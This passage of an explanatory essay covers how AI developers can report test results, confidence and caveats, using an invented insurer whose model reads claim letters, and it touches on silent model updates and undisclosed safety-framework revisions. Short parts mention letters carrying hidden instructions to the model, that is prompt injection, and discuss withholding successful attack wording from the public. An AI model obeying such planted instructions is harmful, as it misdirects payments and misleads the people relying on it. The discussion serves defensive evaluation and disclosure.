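The interval doesn't account for grading mistakes. Another AI model often grades the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of ten governments and the bodies they run, advises evaluators to compare that model's grades with human judgements on a representative sample. If the grader passes one wrong amount in five, a measured error rate of 2% means a true rate of 2.5%.

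Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a shorter format in *EvalCards*. Their card lists the languages and types of input the developer tested, then each ability with its test, scoring rule and result. They argue that even seeing what nobody evaluated is useful. Their sample card for OLMo 2, an open model, lists English as the only language tested, so an insurer that receives letters in Welsh would know it had to run its own test.

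The sample card gives no ranges or grades of confidence. For example, it reports 85.1% on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. With that many problems, chance alone gives a range of about 83% to 87%. The card's safety score, 80.6, is an average of six tests. A model that scored 95 on five of them and 8.6 on the sixth would get the same average. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they could not break the score down because the model's developer had published only the average.

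Developers could improve a great deal just by following these lists, since *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of published results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. A more specialised list, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities alone. But ISED's list and the EvalCard both describe a test that has already happened, and neither covers what a customer should do if its own material is different.

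### What a single confidence figure leaves out

A developer might prefer to summarise everything in one number, such as "we are 95% confident that this model is safe for insurance letters". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found how hard such a number is to justify. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose.

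One claim in a longer safety case is that a developer would notice a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. For this to hold, the developer must detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and switch the model off within one more. Each step depends on some evidence and on an assumption about that evidence, which makes six parts. The seventh part is the reasoning that the three steps together are enough.

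If the parts are independent and all of them must hold, the confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each. To reach 95% with seven equal parts,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.3%

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. A total doubt of 5%, shared equally among seven parts, leaves 0.71% for each, which again means about 99.3% confidence in every part. This method doesn't require the parts to be independent, because the chance that at least one part fails can't be larger than the sum of the parts' separate chances of failing.

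Few engineers could honestly claim 99.3% confidence in a judgement about the future. Barrett and colleagues also tried illustrative confidence values between 60% and 90% for the seven parts. Multiplying these gave an overall confidence of about 17%. The cautious method adds up the doubts instead, and they came to 150%, so it could not guarantee any confidence.

The insurer's case is similar. The claim "at most 0.5% of amounts will be wrong in your product" could also rest on seven parts:

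- The test letters resemble the insurer's.
- The people who marked the test knew the right amounts.
- The insurer's scanner is as good as the developer's.
- The instructions to the model are equivalent.
- The insurer is using the version that the developer tested.
- The payment software copies the amount correctly.
- Next month's letters will resemble this month's.

An engineer who felt 90% sure of each part should be only 48% sure of the whole claim.

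That calculation assumes the parts are independent, which may be wrong. If the engineer is 95% sure of each part, the calculation gives 70% for the claim. But the true figure could be as high as 95% if the parts are either all true or all false, or as low as 65% if no two are ever false together. So even with a good estimate for each part, a developer also needs to know how the parts are related.

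Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can be more confident in a claim when several different arguments support it. If a laboratory test and a six-month trial would each be enough to establish the claim, and each has an independent 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is 4%. The developer could also make a weaker claim, since it may have little confidence that the error rate is below 0.5% but high confidence that it is below 5%.

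The main trouble with a single figure is that an integrator can't tell from it where the doubt is. Suppose the engineer is 99% sure of six parts but only 60% sure that the letters are similar. The result is about 56%, almost the same as for seven parts at 92% each. In the first case, the software team can test the model on its own letters and might raise the total to 93%. In the second, settling any one of the doubts would raise it only to about 61%.

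Barrett and colleagues conclude that such figures are more useful for comparing doubts than as absolute measures of safety. They recommend that developers show the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of agreement separately, beside any overall number. A developer could do this on one page. Both the product and the page would still leave out an eighth part if nobody thought to list it.

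### One caveat rewritten

A common kind of warning is "may make mistakes; not for high-stakes use". The insurer cannot tell from this whether a £1,000 payment for a roof is high stakes. The version below is for claim letters, and all its details are invented. It describes the improved model from the earlier calculations, which made no errors on 600 typed letters.

| Part | What the developer would write |
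|---|---|
| What we tested | Version 4.2, with the attached instructions, on 600 typed English letters about home repairs, each from a different sender. Two people agreed on the right amounts beforehand. |
| Result | No wrong amounts. On letters like these, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or 1 in 200 (95% confidence). |
| Confidence | Medium, for typed letters at other insurers. Our own staff ran the only test, on clean scans from two insurers. |
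| What we did not test | Handwriting, missing pages, other languages, and letters with hidden instructions to the model. |
| Which way we may be wrong | Expect more errors than we found, because everyday scans are worse than ours. Our engineers guess that the rate on handwriting could be as high as 5%, from their experience with an earlier model. |
| A check you can run | Try 600 of your own handwritten letters with known amounts. No errors would suggest a rate below about 0.5%. Thirty errors would suggest 3.5% to 7%. |
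| Safeguard | Until then, send handwritten letters to a person. Have a person approve any payment that you could not afford to get wrong. |
| What ends this statement | A new model version, further training, or a change to the instructions or the scanner. |

Many developers will have no claim letters, so their statement would be shorter: "We have not tested this model on claim letters. Our nearest test used printed invoices, and we do not know how well it predicts your error rate. Try 600 of your own letters first, and have a person check every amount until you have the result." The statement gives no error rate, but the software team could start acting on it the same day.

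### How well the evidence supports each part

The range beside the result has the best support, because large experiments found that a numerical range hardly reduced readers' trust. The 0.5% comes from the rule of three, which assumes the letters are independent, so the developer mentions that each came from a different sender.

A developer also has good reason to list what it did not test. Drug labels already do this, and in the 2011 trial with imaginary drugs, a sentence or two about missing evidence changed many people's choices. The insurer's regret calculation also supports this, though it is invented.

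The case for describing the test in detail rests on evidence that a model's score can change with the material and the instructions, not on evidence about readers.

The evidence for including a grade of confidence is weaker. Labelling evidence as low quality had only small effects on readers, with or without a reason, and AI developers have no agreed meaning for "medium". The reason is probably more useful to the software team than the grade, because the team learns from it that nobody outside the company has repeated the test. This is a judgement, and the experiments with the public do not support it.

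The evidence on checks and safeguards is mixed. Doctors often skipped the laboratory tests that drug warnings called for, so many integrators would probably skip the 600-letter check. In the 2011 trial, adding advice to the explanation had no further benefit. Including both here still seems right, because the best response to untested handwriting is less obvious than choosing another drug.

The parts on the direction of error and on what ends the statement rest on judgement alone. IPCC authors are supposed to give the direction when they know it but not the size, but this established practice doesn't show that readers benefit. A developer can also get the direction wrong. NAAIMES warns that poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, while fitting the method too closely to the test makes it look more capable. If engineers tried 40 sets of instructions on the same 600 letters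 and kept the best, a result of zero errors would partly reflect luck. They should choose the instructions using one set of letters and measure the error rate on another.

Nobody has tried the eight parts together on real integrators either. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether people given information about uncertainty rely on a system more sensibly or just become overconfident in that information. The insurer might treat 0.5% as a guarantee for all its letters, even though the next few lines of the statement explain why it isn't one.

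### Version numbers that stay the same

The statement no longer applies once the model changes, so the insurer needs to know when that happens. It may not be able to tell from the name it uses to call the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 June 2026 the company updated `chat-latest`, a name that always points to the newest fast model in ChatGPT. A product that used this name would have switched models that day without any change to its own code.

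Developers also offer names that stay fixed to one version of a model. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that its general names can expose users to "silent updates" in behaviour and price, and advises customers who want control to name an exact version. Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID and gives each new version a new ID. Some of its older models, though, still have a shorter name that switches to the latest release.

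A developer that gives a model a fixed name is promising not to change the model, but customers can't inspect it directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an attempt to detect changes from outside. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The researchers requested one such set of probabilities from each of 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the models.

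Of the 37 changes, 34 were in models whose weights are public. An integrator might expect such a model to stay the same, since anyone can keep a copy, but the hosting company decides which version it runs. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, two hosts replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. A shift in probabilities does not prove that a model's answers got worse, and some of these changes may have made no difference to any customer. *Silent Updates* (2026) explains that they still matter for documentation because the model described in a company's documents may not be the one its customers receive.

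The researchers estimate that this kind of monitoring costs $0.14 a year with their method, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. For services that do not reveal probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for questions to which the model gives two answers almost equally often, because even a tiny change to the model can alter that balance.

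After detecting a change, the insurer still needs to find out whether the model reads amounts correctly. For that, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that integrators keep a fixed set of tests and block any new version that fails them. The insurer could use its 600 typed letters as the tests and block any version that gets an amount wrong. A version with a 1% error rate would almost certainly fail, but one with a 0.25% error rate would pass about 22% of the time. The insurer can only block an update if the developer lets it choose when to switch versions. Otherwise it has to run the letters through the model regularly and stop the automated payments when the result changes.

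### Telling existing customers what changed

An updated statement is useful only if it reaches the companies that relied on the old one. Developers already have a way to reach them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on 2 June 2026 the company notified developers using its older image models that it would remove those models on 1 December. A developer could notify customers the same way when it discovers that a model misreads handwriting.

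*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system card with its own version number and change history. In its invented example, users get dangerous medical advice from a health chatbot by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the flaw the identifier ASH-2025-0142, fixes it, and updates the card from version 1.2 to 1.3. The new entry in the change history lists the flaw, the fix and the parts of the system that changed.

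A computer could also read the card. The insurer's software might compare the version in the developer's statement with the version it is calling and, if they differ, send every letter to a claims handler without anyone having to notice an email. But each company would issue its own identifiers until some central body took over, so two companies could give the same flaw different names, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge.

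The developer also has to state in the notice what changed. Developers often fail to do this in a related kind of document, the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous abilities. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared the old and new text for eight framework revisions that came with some explanation from the company, and counted 392 material changes. Readers could not have identified 64% of these changes (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) from the companies' explanations. The share falls to 30% if a mention of the general subject counts as identifying a change.

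Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. In their explanations, they did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level partly as a substantial speedup in AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. When it revised the text, it removed the number and the dates but announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

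Companies sometimes replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of those edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but one by Meta narrowed the range of models its framework covered. AI models did much of the coding for this study and no second person repeated it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu also left out model cards and system cards, and companies may be more open or less open about revising the caveats in those.

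Zhu's remedy is a list of every material change and its direction, which would work equally well for caveats. When the developer releases version 4.3 of its model, it could write to the insurer:

- Handwriting: 12 wrong amounts in 600 letters, or 2% (range 1.1% to 3.5%). We had not tested this before.
- Typed letters: 2 wrong in 600, compared with none for version 4.2. The difference may be due to chance.
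- Missing pages: still not tested.

If the developer had improved something else, it could still truthfully describe the same release as "improved document understanding". The insurer would then have no reason to look at its typed letters again.

### False precision and length

The 0.5% figure can look more exact than it is, because it allows only for chance in the choice of letters. It leaves out bad scans, wrong instructions and everything else in the list of seven parts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, warns that the usual ways of reporting test scores can mix up different notions of performance or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. The rewritten caveat gives both the rate on the 600 test letters, which was 0%, and the rate on all letters of that kind, which could be up to 0.5%. Printing only the 0% would be more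 misleading.

The objection is stronger against the engineers' guess of 5%. Someone at the insurer will copy it into a spreadsheet, where it will look like any other number. But if the developer left it out, the insurer's team would have to make up an upper limit while knowing less about the model. The developer therefore labels the figure as a guess in the statement and explains what the engineers based it on. If the engineers have no basis for a guess, they should say so.

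The rewritten caveat takes a minute or two to read, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and 200 like it would fill a book. An integrator needs only the one or two about its own kind of work, so the developer could publish them separately and let customers search by task. Length is also a problem for developers. Dhar and colleagues kept their card short partly because developers who release models quickly don't have time to complete long forms.

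Writing down what it does not know takes a developer less time than testing. If two people each spend three minutes finding the right amount in each of 600 letters, they need 60 hours in total. A developer will do that testing for the model's most common uses and use the shorter statement for the rest.

### Repetition and attackers

Evidence from medicine on whether people stop noticing repeated warnings is mixed. Doctors override many of the safety alerts on their screens, yet repeated FDA warnings about a drug tended to have larger effects. One possible explanation is that doctors learn to ignore warnings that are usually irrelevant.

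The insurer can limit this by showing a warning only where it is likely to matter. If a warning appears on every letter and the error rate is 0.5%, a claims handler will find an error in about one letter in 200. If it appears only on handwritten letters, where the rate is 5%, she will find an error in about one in 20. For the same reason, the developer should contact customers when a result, a limit or a safeguard changes, but not when it corrects a spelling mistake.

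Details can also help people who want to cheat the insurer. ISED advises evaluators to tailor what they reveal to the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the company responsible for the system may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. The developer of the claims model could say publicly whether it has tested the model against hidden instructions and, if so, how often attacks succeed. It would give the exact wording of successful attacks only to customers who had agreed to keep it confidential.

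Sidhpurwala and colleagues make a similar distinction and argue from the history of open-source software, where public scrutiny helped people find and fix flaws faster. All five work for Red Hat, a company built on open-source software. Their argument is also weaker for AI models. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code in a day, but a developer may have to retrain a model that obeys hidden instructions and still not remove the weakness completely. Until the weakness is removed, anyone who learns the wording of those instructions can exploit it.

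The developer should also keep most of its test letters private, even if they contain no secrets. ISED warns that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. A future model might then get all 600 amounts right because it had seen the answers, and its error rate would not measure how well it handles new letters. The developer can publish a few invented letters so that the insurer can judge how closely they resemble its own.
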